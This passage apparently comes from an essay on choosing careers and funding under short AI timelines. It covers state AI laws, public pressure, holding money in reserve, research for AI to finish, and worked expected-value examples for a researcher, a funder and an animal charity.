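State laws can also be undone. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original. But in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The leading federal bill would now let stronger state laws stand.

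### Public pressure and political will

Public concern has grown quickly enough to affect an election. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Wiblin cites polling in which 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But this concern has not yet led to a binding federal limit on AI development. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that most people share this concern but don't yet treat it as a priority, and that if they did, the public could have more effect than the AI companies.

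Public pressure can conflict with private influence. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, supports a global pause but opposes telling careful companies to stop alone and worried staff to resign. He thinks this would weaken the companies' internal safety work, and that this work will matter most if there is no pause. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that public resignations clearly work and that anyone helping to build something so dangerous needs a very good reason to continue. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, also thinks insiders exaggerate the danger of involving the public.

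Alexander's concern seems reasonable for a company with ten safety staff, where each departure matters a lot. It is a weaker reason for outsiders to keep quiet, since a leader under public pressure can still take advice from someone inside.

Some advocates went further in 2026 and argued that the bottleneck had become political will rather than research. They said researchers already know many useful precautions that companies and governments don't adopt. They blamed this partly on how rarely officials hear about the danger. Many senior officials had never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI, and American AI governance had about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. One meeting rarely changes anyone's mind, so officials need to hear the same warning repeatedly from people who don't work together. These advocates wanted to reach between 100 and 1,000 decision-makers, a much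 larger group than the heads of the AI companies.

Events in 2026 partly support the advocates, because measures that needed governments lagged even where written proposals existed. Some of the advocates admit that the organisations they run would benefit if money shifted away from research.

More political will could also produce bad rules if nobody has done the detailed work. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) warns that some draft conditions for federally licensed evaluators could exclude experienced non-profits such as METR. An advocate who can't explain why METR should qualify might help pass a law that makes outside testing worse. The argument is therefore strongest for precautions that researchers have already worked out, and weak for questions such as how to control an AI far more capable than people.

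### Holding money for later

Money held in reserve can go to whatever seems most useful later, but it achieves nothing until someone spends it. MacAskill and Taylor note that the effective altruism community has grown by roughly 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, it would have two to six times its present resources after eight years. That would be a strong reason to wait if the money were still useful by then.

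Suppose a fund earns 7% a year, and each year there is a 10% chance that the world changes so much that the money no longer helps. Its expected usefulness after a year is

1.07 × 0.9 = 0.963

The fund loses almost 4% of its expected value each year and would need to earn about 11% to break even. It does better if money can still buy something valuable during a takeoff, such as computing power for safety research. The funder should agree terms with likely recipients in advance, because a grant that takes six months to approve could arrive after a five-month takeoff is over.

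Shares in the leading AI companies probably suit short timelines better than long ones, because over a longer period the companies may lose their lead or their share prices may collapse. But the shares might be worth most when there is hardly any time left to spend the money.

### Research for AI to finish

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that research can be useful even if people have no hope of finishing it before takeoff. Researchers can clarify a problem and record which approaches look promising, and a later AI can continue from there. Without this groundwork, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study.

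One reader replied that AI agents will pursue a line of research only if the company's leaders, or AI that the leaders trust, choose it. If so, this investment also depends on the few people in charge. Another reader expected outsiders to have access to nearly the best models and to continue the research themselves. That could work in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one companies might keep their best models private and use most of their computing power for their own projects.

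A third reader guessed that short timelines make this kind of research about ten times less useful, because the same hours could go to safety work on existing models. There is little evidence yet to settle the dispute. In November 2026 Mowshowitz reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse than expected on safety research tasks. In *The Curve Bends You*, he calls letting AI work out how to align its successors close to the worst possible plan. Leaving the work to AI looks safer for mathematics and other work that people can check than for questions about what an AI should value.

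### Three people with different decisions

A mid-career safety researcher who already knows people at two AI companies puts the chance of a fast, concentrated transition at 40%. With the invented numbers above, the tie is worth 0.4 × 0.035 = 0.014 and the campaign is worth 0.4 × 0.001 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.0124. The difference is too small to matter, so she should choose the work she would do better. If she had no contacts and needed two years to earn any trust, her chance of having access might halve to 0.25, and the campaign would clearly be worth more.

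She could also work for an outside evaluator. Wiblin says there are too few qualified evaluators to audit every leading company in depth. The work would bring her close to the companies and would still be useful if new laws required audits. If the job were worth 0.02 in a fast, concentrated transition and 0.015 otherwise, its expected value would be 0.017, more than either of the other options, because it does fairly well in both cases.

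A funder with $50 million can split it between several options. The first $2 million for Californian policy work might pay for the best people available, but by the tenth $2 million there might be nobody useful left to hire. The funder could spend $15 million during 2027 on evaluators and policy staff, promise $20 million over ten years to organisations that need time to grow, and keep $15 million in reserve for an emergency. A funder more confident in short timelines would spend more in 2027, but only while there were still good people to hire.

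By contrast, if an animal charity's advice has only a 2% chance of changing a chief executive's choice, the tie to that executive beats the campaign only when a fast, concentrated transition is at least 89% likely. The charity's current campaigns may also help animals within a year or two, and nothing that happens after takeoff can undo that help. The charity also seeks trajectory impact, for which MacAskill and Taylor favour later dates.

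The charity could reasonably assign one employee to follow AI companies' policies on animals, especially if that person already has friends at those companies, and keep everyone else on campaigns that will produce results soon. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez urges people who expect superintelligence within a year or two to move into AI safety, including those who now work to help animals. An employee who agrees should probably change jobs rather than try to turn the charity into an AI safety group, because its donors gave their money to help animals.

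| Event | Researcher | Funder | Animal charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI starts to choose good research directions without people | Use existing contacts at once and drop projects that need more than a year | Start spending the emergency money | Finish the campaigns closest to success |
| California calls a special session on AI | Offer to help draft the law | Pay for drafting and for training evaluators | Make no change |
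| An AI company shuts out its evaluators | Move to policy work or speak publicly | Stop funding projects that rely on voluntary access | Expect less from private outreach |
| An AI company asks outsiders what its models should value | Comment only on safety | Pay for a few careful submissions | Send its best-prepared person |
| The main contact at a company leaves | Reconsider the tie within a month | Ask grantees who else they know there | Return that employee to other work unless another contact exists |

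A year in which nothing dramatic happens should also change the answer. Suppose someone at the start of 2027 gives a 30% chance that a fast, concentrated transition begins that year, a 20% chance that it begins later, and a 50% chance that it never happens. The total of 50% is above the 37% break-even chance, so the tie looks better. If 2027 passes without such a transition, the remaining chance is

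20 / (20 + 50) ≈ 29%

The campaign is now the better choice. It was reasonable for the person to take the risk seriously in 2027, and the remaining 29% chance is still too high to dismiss in 2028.
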